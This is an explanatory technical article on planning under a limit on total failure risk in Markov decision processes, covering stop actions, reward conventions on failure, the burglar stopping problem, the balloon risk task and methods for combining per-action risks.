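# Planning under a limit on total failure risk when every action can end the episode and the agent may stop early

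## The problem and how to write it as a Markov decision process

Planning under a limit on total failure risk is a problem in sequential decision-making, a subject studied in operations research, control engineering and artificial intelligence. An agent, such as a rover, a drone or a computer program, earns reward by acting. Each action carries a small probability of a failure that ends the episode, and the agent may stop early to keep what it has earned. The planner looks for the way of acting that earns the most reward on average while keeping the total probability of failure over the episode under a stated limit.

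In a small example, an agent can repeat one action as often as it likes. Each repetition earns one unit of reward and has a 1% chance of failure, which wipes out everything earned so far. The agent may stop before any repetition and keep its total. Its owner accepts a total failure probability of at most 5%. The agent can plan five actions within that limit, because the probability of failing at some point is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. A sixth action would raise it to 5.9%. With no limit, an agent maximizing average reward would plan to stop after about a hundred actions and would fail in about 63% of its episodes.

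### States, actions and policies

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the usual way to write such a problem. It models step-by-step choice, where the probability of each next state is known and depends only on the current state and action. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor.

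A state describes everything about the present situation that is relevant to what can happen next. An action is a choice available to the agent in that state. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward function assigns a number to each action, or to each action together with its outcome. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The running example uses γ = 1, so a unit of reward earned at the fortieth action counts as much as one earned at the first.

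An episode is one run from the starting state to an end. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of actions, for each situation. In the running example, "continue until you hold five units, then stop" is a policy. A policy's expected reward is the average total reward over all the episodes it could produce, weighted by their probabilities. The five-unit policy ends with 5 units in 95.1% of episodes and with nothing in the other 4.9%, so its expected reward is 4.75.

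The Markov assumption means that the hundredth action has the same 1% chance of failure as the first, whatever happened in between. If parts wear out, the designer has to include the wear in the state.

### Adding failure and the stop action

An agent with one state and one action, which gives one unit of reward each time, collects reward forever. To model failure, the designer adds a sink: a state in which every action leads back to the same state with probability 1 and gives reward 0. *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2020) uses sinks to represent failures, such as the destruction of the agent, after which the agent can no longer interact with its environment.

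Each action has a failure probability, p. In the running example p is 0.01 everywhere, but in most applications it varies with the state and the action. A rover, for example, runs more risk on a slope than on flat ground. Some models assign failure probabilities to states instead, as *A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Constrained MDPs* (2022) does. An action's failure probability is then the average of the failure probabilities of the states it may lead to, weighted by the chance of arriving in each.

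The last addition is the stop action, which immediately ends the episode and gives the agent the reward it has accumulated so far. It leads with certainty to a stopped state, which is a sink with no further reward. The designer must keep this state separate from the failure state, although nothing happens in either, because only failure counts against the risk limit. *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) does this by marking some of the terminal states as failure states. The risk of a policy is then the probability that the episode ends in a marked state.

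The model also assumes that stopping is safe. That is reasonable for a program that can exit, but a drone in flight has to land first, and landing can go wrong. For such an agent, the stop action needs its own failure probability, and it runs some risk even if it decides to stop immediately.

### Why the reward earned so far belongs in the state

The state must also include the total the agent holds, because the choice between acting and stopping can depend on it. Suppose two agents are in the same location and face the same action, which adds 1 unit but has a 1% risk of losing everything. If an agent holds 2 units, acting once and then stopping gives 0.99 × 3 = 2.97 units on average, which is better than stopping immediately. An agent holding 200 units should stop, since acting once more would leave it with an average of 0.99 × 201 = 198.99. If the state records only the location, no policy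 based on the state can treat these agents differently. The loss on failure would also depend on something other than the state and action, which the definition of an MDP does not allow.

Adding the running total to the state fixes this. The running example then has one state for each number of units in hand (0, 1, 2 and so on), plus the two sinks.

| Present state | Action | Next state | Probability | Reward |
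|---|---|---|---|---|
| n units in hand | continue | n + 1 units in hand | 0.99 | 0 |
| n units in hand | continue | failure | 0.01 | 0 |
| n units in hand | stop | stopped | 1 | n |
| failure | any | failure | 1 | 0 |
| stopped | any | stopped | 1 | 0 |

In this version the agent receives its total reward when it stops and nothing before then. An agent that fails therefore receives nothing, and the model needs no special treatment of failure. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (Otsubo, 2024) handles costs the same way. Its state consists of the position and the cost accumulated so far, and the model counts that cost only on the step that reaches the goal.

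A designer can also give the agent one unit of reward after each action it survives and subtract all n units on failure. Both schemes need n in the state, and without discounting they give the same total reward in every episode that ends in a stop or a failure. With discounting, the totals differ. At γ = 0.95, ten units given one at a time from the start are worth 8.03, while ten units given together after the tenth action are worth 5.99. Discounting therefore gives an agent that receives its reward all at once a reason to stop early that is unrelated to risk.

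Including the total reward so far in the state increases the number of states. The increase is small in the running example, because every action gives the same reward and the total is just a count of actions. But a robot with 1,000 possible positions and whole-number totals from 0 to 60 needs 61,000 states, and when rewards are arbitrary real numbers, the number of possible totals has no natural limit. Rounding reduces the number of states. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) uses it for a similar problem, where accumulated cost is limited and the remaining budget is carried alongside the state. It rounds the starting budget down and each cost up, so the rounded problem never looks safer than the real one. A planner that tracks reward can similarly round rewards down.

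### What failure does to the reward

So far we have assumed that failure wipes out all the reward the agent has collected. This is one of several conventions, and published models often use a different one without pointing it out. In an ordinary MDP, a failure state that "yields no reward" yields none from that moment on, and the agent keeps the reward it collected earlier. The formal model of Brázdil and colleagues works this way.

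One of their examples is nearly a small version of the running example. From the starting state, one action gives a reward of 1 and leads back to the start or to failure with equal probability. The other leads safely to a sink and gives no reward. The discount factor is 0.95 and the risk limit is 0.6. Taking the risky action once and then stopping has a failure probability of 0.5, and planning to take it twice raises that to 0.75, which exceeds the limit. But the agent keeps the first unit of reward even if the action that earned it leads to failure, so only the risk limit gives it a reason to stop.

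If the agent keeps the reward it collected before a failure, a constant survival probability acts as a discount factor. The agent collects the unit of reward from action t only if it survives t actions, which has probability 0.99ᵗ, so its expected reward over n actions is 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99ⁿ. An agent that could never fail but discounted the future by 1% per step would give its rewards the same weights. Otsubo applies the equivalence in reverse, converting a discount factor γ into a probability 1 − γ that the process ends at each step. The equivalence holds only while the survival probability p is constant, because if p differs between actions, each action has its own discount factor and no single γ can replace them.

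Under a third convention, each action has a cost, and the agent tries to reach a goal at the lowest expected total cost. Failure lowers the total because no costs are added after it. Suppose two routes both need 100 actions at a cost of 1 each, with a 1% failure probability per action on the first route and 5% on the second. The expected cost is 63.4 on the first route and 19.9 on the second. The second route's expected cost is lower because the agent usually fails early. It reaches the goal in only 0.6% of episodes, against 36.6% on the first route. A stop action makes the problem worse, since an agent that stops immediately incurs no cost.

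The obvious fix is to add a penalty for failure. In the two-route case, the penalty must exceed about 121 before the safer route wins, a threshold that is hard to guess without calculating it. Otsubo remarks that in an earlier model with a finite penalty, the relation between the penalty and the resulting failure probability is unclear. Another fix is to average the cost over successful episodes only. Both routes then cost exactly 100, so a separate limit on failure is needed to choose between them.

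The three conventions give these results for an agent that plans to take a fixed number of actions, each with a 1% failure probability:

| Planned actions | Failure probability | Expected reward, all lost on failure | Expected reward, earlier reward kept | Expected cost, one unit per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 4.75 | 4.85 | 4.90 |
| 20 | 18.2% | 16.36 | 18.03 | 18.21 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 36.60 | 62.76 | 63.40 |
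| 300 | 95.1% | 14.71 | 94.14 | 95.10 |

The choice of convention hardly matters at five actions, but at 300 it determines whether a plan looks poor or excellent. A mistake in the convention therefore goes unnoticed under a tight risk limit and becomes visible when someone loosens or removes the limit.

The right convention depends on the application. Pictures that a rover has already sent home still count if it later falls into a crater, but a probe bringing back samples loses them all if it crashes. Many missions have both kinds of earnings, and then the state needs to hold only those that a failure would erase.

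### Four ways for an episode to end

An episode of the running example ends when the agent stops or fails. Other problems add a goal, such as a landing site or a finished task, and most practical planners add a time limit. Only some of these endings count against the risk limit, and papers differ on which ones.

When the agent chooses to stop, it receives the total and faces no further risk. Failure happens by chance, gives the agent nothing under the convention used here, and is the only ending that the 5% limit covers.

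Reaching a goal ends the episode, as stopping does, but the task defines the goal and the agent cannot declare it at will. Such problems are called stochastic shortest path problems, and they often have dead ends, states from which no policy can reach the goal. The usual safety requirement here is a minimum probability of reaching the goal. *A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Constrained MDPs* subtracts this minimum from 1 to get a risk limit, so a required probability of at least 0.9 permits a failure probability of at most 0.1. This counts every episode that misses the goal as a failure, so an agent that stops before its first action has a failure probability of 1 in a goal problem, compared with 0 in the running example. Otsubo likewise bounds the probability of never reaching the goal, which includes cases where the agent wanders forever unharmed.

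Running out of time is the easiest ending to get wrong. Brázdil and colleagues search only up to a fixed number of steps, and when a simulated run reaches that horizon without a failure, they set both its future risk and its future reward to zero. This is harmless if the agent has already received its reward. But if the model gives reward only when the agent stops, an agent that reaches the horizon gets nothing, even though it never failed. The designer has to decide whether an agent that runs out of time receives its total, as if it had stopped, or loses it. In some problems, surviving until the time limit is the whole aim. For example, *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (Wang and Gros, 2022) treats a mission as safe if the system stays inside a permitted region at every step up to a fixed final one.

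These distinctions also matter for record-keeping. If a log gives only the length of each episode, a reader cannot tell whether a five-action episode ended because the agent chose to stop, because the fifth action caused a failure, or because the designer cut the training run short.

### The limit as a formula

Two formulas complete the model. The first defines a constrained MDP, an MDP in which the policy must maximise expected reward while keeping the expected total of a second quantity under a limit. With r for reward, c for the second quantity, which the literature calls a cost, and d for its limit, the task is to choose the policy π that will

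maximise E_π[ Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E_π[ Σₜ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d.

The second is the chance constraint, a requirement that an unwanted event have at most a stated probability. Here the event is failure at any time in the episode, and the stated probability is the risk limit Δ:

Pr_π( sₜ is the failure state for some t ) ≤ Δ.

A limit on expected cost is generally different from a limit on the probability of failure. As Lu and Yi point out, a limit on expected cost does little to rule out rare disasters, because the average can be low even when a few episodes have very high costs. The two limits can be made equivalent when the failure state is absorbing. *Risk-aware UAV-UGV Rendezvous with Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2022), which plans the meeting of a drone with a ground vehicle, assigns a cost of 1 to the step that enters the failure state and 0 to every other step. The agent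 can enter that state only once, so the total cost of an episode is 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not, and the expected total is the failure probability. Setting d = Δ therefore turns the chance-constrained problem into an ordinary constrained MDP.

The failure cost has to be undiscounted, whether or not the reward is discounted. Kushwaha and colleagues discount both in their definition, as is common in reinforcement learning. With γ = 0.95, a failure after twenty steps would then count as about 0.36 of a failure, so a policy could keep the discounted cost within the limit while its actual probability of failure exceeded it.

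### How the field developed

The idea of putting a probability inside a constraint goes back to *Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959). The paper already covers planning over time, where each decision follows a rule that responds to what has happened so far, and illustrates the method with an industrial example. The method first finds the best probability distributions, then looks for decision rules that come as close to them as possible.

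Water engineers took up the dynamic version in the 1970s. Dynamic programming, which solves a sequential problem backwards from its last step, could find the reservoir policy with the highest expected benefit. *Optimum Reservoir Operating Policies and the Imposition of a Reliability Constraint* (Askew, 1974) showed that such policies may carry significant probabilities of system failure, and proposed a fixed penalty for each failure to reduce them. *Chance‐constrained dynamic programing and the optimization of water resource systems* (Askew, 1974) found the size of that penalty by iterative search.

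Rossman gave the method a firmer basis in 1977. According to Ono, Pavone and colleagues (2014), in *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*, Rossman limited the expected number of failures and used a Lagrange multiplier, in effect a penalty on each failure, to turn the constrained problem into an unconstrained one. Wang and Gros recount that Rossman saw no clear way to include a limit on the probability of any failure over the whole horizon, because that probability is not a sum of separate contributions from each step. A reservoir can run short in more than one season, so the expected number of shortages can differ from the probability of at least one. In the running example there can be at most one failure, so the two quantities are equal and limiting one limits the other.

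The best policy under a probability limit may have to choose at random between actions. Sniedovich and Nielsen (1983), in *Reliability constrained reservoir control problems*, judged that water planners were unlikely to accept such policies because their field commonly interprets probability as frequency. They still considered randomized policies useful as an upper bound against which to measure policies without randomness.

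Eitan Altman's 1999 book gathered the general theory of constrained MDPs. Kushwaha and colleagues credit it with the result that a finite constrained MDP has an optimal policy that does not change over time, though the policy may need to choose actions randomly. They also describe constrained MDPs as the prevalent framework in recent work on safe reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error under safety constraints.

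The modern form of the problem comes from spacecraft. Ono and colleagues report that ground operators for the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity decided whether to correct the trajectory before atmospheric entry by checking the probability of a safe landing against a threshold. The threshold was 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity, which correspond to risk limits of 9% and 4%. Operators on Earth cannot steer the landing itself because the signal delay is too long. For the 2012 Curiosity mission, the delay was 14 minutes and the descent took 7. Ono and colleagues wanted the spacecraft to manage the risk on board. They replaced the limit on the probability of any failure with a stricter limit on the expected number of failures, which dynamic programming can handle, and tested the result on real Martian terrain with four million states at each time step.

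Later work changed the limit, addressed larger problems, or allowed for unknown transition probabilities. *Vulcan* (2018), an algorithm for vehicle missions, lets the permitted failure probability rise with the mission's reward. Brázdil and colleagues combined tree search with learned predictions of reward and risk. Their method handled problems with up to about 6.5 million states, compared with 752 in the largest benchmark for an earlier method, but it lacks the earlier method's formal guarantees. In September 2026, Lu and Yi studied the case where the transition probabilities are unknown. For a class of problems in which each action has only a few possible outcomes, they proved how many samples are enough to find a near-optimal policy that respects the limit, and that no learner can do so with substantially fewer.

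## When to stop if only expected reward counts

A planner first needs to know what the agent would do with no risk limit, because that shows how much a limit reduces the reward. Without the risk limit, the running example is a case of the burglar problem, a standard exercise in optimal stopping theory. This branch of probability studies when to end a random process to get the best average payoff.

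### The burglar problem

Ferguson (2008), in *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, considers a burglar who may retire at any time and keep the accumulated loot. Each successful burglary adds to the loot, but capture takes all of it and ends the burglar's career. Ferguson assumes that the takings are nonnegative and independent, with a known mean μ, and that every burglary has the same probability of capture, p.

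Suppose the burglar holds s. Retiring now gives s. One more burglary followed by retirement gives (1 − p)(s + μ) on average. The burglar should therefore retire as soon as

s ≥ (1 − p)(s + μ), which is the same as s ≥ μ(1 − p)/p.

Acting once more has an expected loss of p × s and an expected gain of (1 − p) × μ. The loss grows with every success while the gain stays the same, so the loss eventually exceeds the gain. In the running example, μ is 1 and p is 0.01, so the threshold is 99 units.

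The threshold depends only on the average haul. Weber's course note *burglar problem* (2016) derives the same formula for exponentially distributed hauls, where small ones are common and large ones rare. When hauls vary, the burglar has to track the total, since one large haul can mean he should retire many nights earlier. In the running example every action earns one unit, so the agent can fix the number of actions before it starts.

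Anything else the agent would lose by failing also counts towards s. In *Solutions to the Exercises of Chapter 1*, Ferguson gives the burglar an initial fortune, which he loses along with the loot if he is caught. An agent that starts with 50 units at stake should take only 49 actions, and one that starts with 99 or more has no reason to act.

### Why one step of look-ahead is enough

The rule compares stopping now with stopping after exactly one more action. It ignores longer plans, which might do better. In the burglar problem, longer plans never do better because the loot cannot shrink, so a burglar who has enough to retire tonight will have enough on every later night. Ferguson calls such a problem monotone, meaning that once the one-step comparison favours stopping, it continues to do so whatever happens next.

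With a deadline, the proof works backwards. Suppose the burglar is past the threshold and must retire after 200 burglaries. After 199, the only options are to retire now or after one more, and the one-step comparison shows that retiring now is better. After 198, the burglar would retire at 199 anyway, so the choice is again between retiring now and retiring after one more. The same reasoning applies to each earlier burglary, back to the present night.

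Without a deadline, the proof also has to establish that the distant future adds almost nothing to the expected reward. Weber does this by adding an artificial bonus. A burglar who survives a given number of further nights receives extra loot equal to the threshold on the next success, and so certainly retires. With the bonus, the problem is worth only slightly more than the one with a deadline, because the burglar rarely survives to collect it. In the running example, the chance of surviving 1,000 actions is about 1 in 23,000, and Weber's bound on the extra value is less than 0.05 units.

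Christensen and Irle (2017) point out in *An Elementary Method for the Explicit Solution of Multidimensional Optimal Stopping Problems* that in a monotone problem the same rule is best for every time limit. The agent therefore stops at 99 actions if it has time for 200, and takes all 60 if it only has time for 60.

### When the one-step rule stops too early

If taking one more action is better than stopping, stopping is wrong whatever the later options are, so the one-step rule can err only by stopping too early. This happens when an action that isn't worth taking on its own leads to better ones. Suppose an agent holds 10 units, its next action has a 20% chance of failure, and the 20 actions after that are safe. Each action earns one unit. Taking one action and then stopping gives 0.8 × 11 = 8.8, which is less than 10, but taking all 21 gives 0.8 × 31 = 24.8. Ferguson describes a repair,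 due to Biesterfeld, that takes little computation. It compares stopping now with stopping at each fixed later time, so it would find the 21-action plan.

The rule also fails if an action can reduce the total. Suppose each action the agent survives in the running example adds one unit with probability 0.6 and removes one with probability 0.4. The average gain is 0.2, so the one-step threshold is 19.8 and the agent stops at 20. A formula in Ferguson's chapter *Applications* gives a true threshold of about 21.6, so the agent should continue until it has 22. The one-step threshold is too low because it leaves out the agent's option to continue after a loss and try to win the unit back.

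Christensen and Irle consider a gang whose members retire together but run separate risks, each losing only their own loot if caught. With an average haul of 1 unit and a 1% risk of capture each, the one-step threshold for a pair is 198 units combined. Suppose one holds 150 and the other 48. If they go out again and the police catch only the richer one, the other has about 49 units and should continue alone. At 198 units, stopping now and stopping after one more burglary have equal expected reward, so the option to continue alone makes another burglary worthwhile. If one arrest means the gang loses everything, the problem is the same as for a single burglar with the pooled loot.

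The one-step comparison can also favour stopping too early when the agent learns from each step. In one of Ferguson's exercises, an observer pays for each animal sampled and earns a reward for each new species. The population contains either one species or three equally common ones. After the first animal, the comparison can favour stopping, even though a second animal of a different species would show that a third species remains to be found.

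But the rule can still work when the burglar doesn't know the average takings. Ferguson also describes a burglar who moves to a new city and has to learn how much its houses yield. If the loot is exponentially distributed and the burglar has a particular prior belief about its average, the problem stays monotone, and the burglar puts the current estimate of μ into the formula. A run of rich houses raises both the total and the threshold. If each burglary carries a 1% risk of capture, this burglar never retires before the hundredth burglary, however much they have taken.

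### Why the agent fails in 63% of episodes

In the running example, a plan of n actions has an expected reward of n(0.99)ⁿ. Adding an action multiplies this by 0.99(n + 1)/n, which is above 1 for n below 99, exactly 1 at 99, and below 1 after that. The expected reward therefore peaks at both 99 and 100 actions, at about 36.6 units. The failure probability is 63.0% for 99 actions and 63.4% for 100, so an owner who dislikes failure at all should choose 99.

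Making the actions safer hardly changes this probability:

| Failure probability per action | Planned actions | Expected reward | Probability of failing in the episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 3.49 | 61.3% |
| 1% | 99 | 36.60 | 63.0% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 367.70 | 63.2% |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 3,678.61 | 63.2% |

The best plan has about 1/p actions, where p is the probability that each action causes failure. As p gets smaller, the chance of surviving the whole plan approaches 1/e, or about 36.8%, so the failure probability approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2%. If each action becomes ten times safer, the agent works ten times as long, earns ten times as much and fails in the same share of episodes, although failures per action fall tenfold. Changing the reward per action does not affect the failure probability, because it scales the gain from continuing and the loss from failure equally. Random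 rewards also make little difference. With exponentially distributed rewards averaging one unit and p at 1%, the failure probability is 63.2%.

The result depends on the agent starting with nothing at stake. The agent that begins with 50 units and takes 49 actions fails in 38.9% of episodes.

It also depends on failure ending the episode. *Applications* covers a variant in which failure wipes out the total but the player starts again from zero, with a small amount deducted for each period of play. With exponential gains averaging 1, a 1% failure probability and a deduction of 0.01 per period, the best threshold rises from 99 to about 460 units. Only about one attempt in a hundred reaches that threshold, and the player needs 9,900 periods on average, but a player who fails now loses only the current total and the time needed to rebuild it.

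### When the risk rises: the balloon task

Few real hazards stay constant. The hazard rises in the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, a psychological test of risk-taking that researchers have also given to language models. The player inflates a balloon on a screen, one pump at a time, and each pump that does not burst it adds a fixed amount to a temporary account. The player can cash out at any time, but a burst empties the account. A new balloon then appears. *DAT1 Polymorphism Is Associated with Risk Taking* (Mata, Hau and colleagues, 2012) used a version with 30 balloons in which each pump earns one euro cent.

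The computer draws each balloon's bursting point at random from 1 to 128, with every number equally likely. The first pump has a 1/128 chance of bursting the balloon. If it survives, the second has a chance of 1/127, and so on until the 128th pump, which is certain to burst it. The chance of surviving n pumps is (128 − n)/128, so the expected reward is n(128 − n)/128. This peaks at 64 pumps, with an expected reward of 32 and a 50% chance of a burst.

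The one-step rule gives the same answer. After n pumps, the chance of bursting on the next one is 1/(128 − n), so the threshold (1 − p)/p is 127 − n. The player should stop once n is at least 127 − n, which first happens at n = 64. *Modeling and Interpreting Real-world Human Risk Decision Making with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2019) uses a version where each pump earns 10 points and calculates the expected gain from pump i as (1290 − 20i)/(129 − i). This is slightly positive at pump 64 and negative at pump 65. Looking one step ahead is enough here because both the total and the hazard only go up.

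A planner that measured the hazard on the first pump and assumed it was constant would choose 127 pumps. It would burst 127 balloons out of 128 and earn about 1 unit per balloon on average instead of 32. The best stopping point also depends on how the hazard rises. *Risky decision-making is associated with residential choice in healthy older adults* describes the burst probability as increasing linearly from 1/128 to 1, but in the standard task it is only 1/65 at the 64th pump. If the probability did rise linearly, from 1/128 to 2/128 to 3/128 and so on, the best stop would be at 11 pumps.

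People usually stop well before 64 pumps. The 23 students in Liu and colleagues' experiment averaged 29 pumps and cashed out on 74% of balloons. Mata and colleagues divided 322 participants into two groups by a gene variant and found averages of about 32 and 34 pumps. These averages don't prove that people dislike risk, because the participants in Mata and colleagues' study did not know the burst probabilities and had to learn them by playing. A fixed plan of 29 pumps still earns 70% of the maximum expected reward, and it bursts 23% of balloons, less than half as many as the best plan.

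### Choosing among several kinds of action

Most agents can choose what to do as well as when to stop. *The burglar problem with multiple options* (Chen and Ross, 2014) studies a burglar who can retire or choose among several types of burglary, each with its own success probability and distribution of takings. It establishes general properties of the best policy and gives a method for solving the problem when the takings are exponentially distributed.

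Looking one step ahead is a poor way to make this choice. Suppose the agent in the running example has a second action that earns 5 units with an 8% chance of failure. When the agent holds nothing, one use of the new action earns 4.6 units on average and one use of the old action earns 0.99, so an agent that looks one step ahead picks the new one. It keeps using the new action until it holds 55 units, then uses the old one until it holds 99. This plan earns 25.4 units on average and fails in 74% of episodes, while using the old action throughout earns 36.6 and fails in 63%. The old action does better because five uses earn the same 5 units as one use of the new action, with a total risk of 4.9% instead of 8%.

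Chen and Ross also connected the problem to packing a knapsack of unknown capacity. An action that fails with probability p has weight −ln(1 − p), so riskier actions weigh more and the weights of successive actions add up. If the capacity follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, the chance that the knapsack holds a total weight W is e^(−W), which is also the chance of surviving those actions. The planner wants the most valuable load, but overloading the knapsack loses everything. The order of packing makes no difference when takings are fixed and known, but when they are random, the burglar can choose the next type of burglary based on the loot so far.

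### Why losing the reward may not be deterrent enough

A separate limit on failure risk can still be useful even though failure already takes everything the agent has earned, because the size of that penalty depends on how much the agent holds. An agent with nothing will accept an action with a 90% chance of failure if the only alternative is to stop, because a 10% chance of one unit is better than zero. If the agent is a rover, its owner may disagree, since a rover that falls into a crater is lost whether it falls on its first move or its ninetieth. The model leaves out the cost of the rover and any harm to other people unless the designer includes them.

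The last actions before the peak also add little expected reward for the failure risk they carry. Stopping after 60 actions instead of 99 reduces the expected reward by about 10%, from 36.6 to 32.8 units, and reduces the failure probability from 63% to 45%. An agent that maximizes expected reward still takes the extra 39 actions.

A designer could make the agent cautious by giving it a concave utility function, in which each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Ferguson shows that the one-step rule still works with such a function. If utility is the square root of the total, the agent in the running example stops at 50 actions and fails in 39.5% of episodes. But this failure probability also barely changes when the actions become safer, staying near 39% for small p. A chance constraint lets the owner set the failure probability directly, whereas an owner using a utility function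 would have to find one that produces the desired probability, and do so again whenever the available actions or their rewards changed.

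## Stating the limit on total failure risk

A risk limit applies to a whole episode, but the agent takes risks one action at a time, so a planner needs a rule for combining them. In the running example, the 5% limit allows five actions, which earn 4.75 units on average. A sixth would raise the average to 5.65 units but also raise the failure probability from 4.90% to 5.85%. The best plan without a limit earns 36.6 units on average, so the limit reduces the expected reward by about 87%.

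### How per-action risks add up

Let pₜ be the probability that action t causes a failure, given that the agent has survived all the earlier actions. The agent survives a plan of n actions only if it survives every one of them, so

Pr(failure) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) = 1 − ∏ₜ(1 − pₜ).

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The total stays within the limit Δ exactly when

Σₜ −ln(1 − pₜ) ≤ −ln(1 − Δ).

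Each action then has a weight, and the limit works like the capacity of a knapsack. An action with a 1% failure probability weighs 0.01005, and one with a 2% failure probability weighs 0.0202. A 5% limit gives a capacity of 0.05129, which is enough for five 1% actions. Three 1% actions and one 2% action also fit, in any order, with a total failure probability of 4.91%.

Without a risk limit, the knapsack had a random capacity. A risk limit adds a fixed capacity, which makes choosing among many different actions computationally hard. Xu and Mannor use this link in *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes* to prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy reaches a target reward with a required probability. No known method is fast on every large case of an NP-hard problem. They turn each knapsack item of weight w into an action with survival probability 2^(−w). A plan then survives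 with probability at least 2^(−W) exactly when its weights total at most W.

Logarithmic weights also let a planner use ordinary route-finding software. *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (Arief, Akarma and Irfan, 2026) simulates a warehouse robot that must limit its probability of contact with moving obstacles. The planner adds a multiple of −ln(1 − p) to the weight of each move, where p is the estimated contact probability, and then runs a shortest-path search to find a compromise between a short route and a safe one.

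The logarithmic sum is exact only for a fixed sequence of risks. Suppose a coin toss at the start decides whether the agent takes no actions or twenty actions with a combined failure risk of 18.2%. The true failure probability is half of that, 9.1%, but averaging the two logarithmic totals and converting back gives 9.6%. This method never underestimates the risk, but it can greatly overestimate it. An action that is certain to fail has infinite weight, so a plan that reaches it in only one of a thousand episodes gets an estimated failure probability of 100%.

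A simpler method is to add up the failure probabilities themselves. Boole's inequality guarantees that the probability of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their probabilities, so

Pr(failure) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ.

The sum exceeds the true total by at most half the square of the sum. For five actions in the running example, the sum is 5% and the true total is 4.90%. For fifty actions, the sum is 50% and the true total is 39.5%. For a hundred actions, the sum reaches 100%, although the agent survives 36.6% of such episodes. A planner that keeps the sum within the limit is always safe, but under a loose limit it stops too early:

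| Risk limit | Actions allowed by the exact total | Expected reward | Actions allowed by the sum | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 5% | 5 | 4.75 | 5 | 4.75 |
| 10% | 10 | 9.04 | 10 | 9.04 |
| 20% | 22 | 17.64 | 20 | 16.36 |
| 50% | 68 | 34.33 | 50 | 30.25 |

### Execution risk

These formulas assume the planner knows the sequence of risks in advance. Usually the next risk depends on where the last action took the agent, so the planner has to average over the possibilities. It does this with the execution risk, which is the probability that the agent will fail at some point if it follows a given policy from its present situation. *RAO* (Santana, Thiebaux and Williams, 2016) derives the execution risk for agents that cannot fully observe their state and so may have failed already without knowing it. *Vulcan* uses the simpler version for agents that always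 know their state.

Write er(s) for the execution risk of a policy π in state s. It equals 1 in the failure state and 0 in the stopped state. In every other state,

er(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) × er(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Separating out the immediate risk p of the chosen action gives

er(s) = p + (1 − p) × (average execution risk of the next state, given survival).

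The planner computes execution risk backwards from the end of the episode. Under the policy that stops at five units, an agent holding five has an execution risk of 0. The risk is 1% with four units, 1.99% with three, 2.97% with two, 3.94% with one and 4.90% with none. The chance constraint requires only that the execution risk in the starting state be at most Δ.

A policy can therefore meet the limit and still lead to situations with a much higher risk. Suppose a rover's first move has a 1% chance of failure. If the rover survives, it ends up on a slope with probability 20% and on flat ground with probability 80%. The rest of the plan has a 10% chance of failure from the slope and 2% from flat ground. The execution risk at the start is 0.01 + 0.99 × (0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.02), or 4.6%. The plan satisfies a 5% limit, but a rover that reaches the slope faces a 10% risk, twice the limit. Whether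 the limit should change after the rover survives its first move is a question for the execution stage.

### Why expected failure cost equals failure probability

Charging a cost of 1 for entering the failure state, as the drone planner described earlier does, fits the limit into a constrained MDP. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, prove that this works. Because the agent can fail only once, the total cost C of an episode is either 1 or 0, so

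E[C] = 1 × Pr(C = 1) + 0 × Pr(C = 0) = Pr(failure).

Expectation is linear, so E[C] is also the sum of the expected costs of the individual steps. This is the additive form that a constrained MDP requires. The proof holds for any policy, including one that chooses at random or uses the whole history.

The expected cost of step t is the probability that the agent reaches step t and fails there. For the five-action plan, these probabilities are 1%, 0.99%, 0.98%, 0.97% and 0.96%, which add up to 4.90%. This sum is exactly the total failure risk because the agent can fail only once. The sum in Boole's inequality is higher because it includes the full 1% for every action, even though an agent that has failed takes no further actions.

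The model must count each failure only once, when the agent enters the failure state. If it adds a cost of 1 for every step spent there, a failure on the first of five actions counts five times. The expected cost of the five-action plan is then 0.148 instead of 0.049, and a limit of 0.05 allows only two actions. Geibel and Wysotzki avoid this repeated counting by adding a final resting state after the failure state. The move from the failure state to the resting state has a cost of 1.

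### When violations can be reversed

Ono and colleagues state that chance constraints over several steps are not additive, so methods for constrained MDPs cannot handle them directly. This does not contradict the proof, because in their model a system that leaves the permitted region may return. One episode can then include several violations, as when a reservoir runs short in more than one season.

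Suppose a drone has a 2% chance of meeting a gust that holds it outside its corridor for five steps, and otherwise stays inside. The probability of a violation is 2%, while the expected number of steps outside is 0.1. A planner that limits the expected number to 0.05 rejects this flight, even though its violation probability is under 5%. Ono and colleagues, who use this stricter limit, cite a result that the gap between the expected number and the probability is of order Δ² if violations at different steps are independent. In the gust example the violations occur together, and the gap is four times the true probability.

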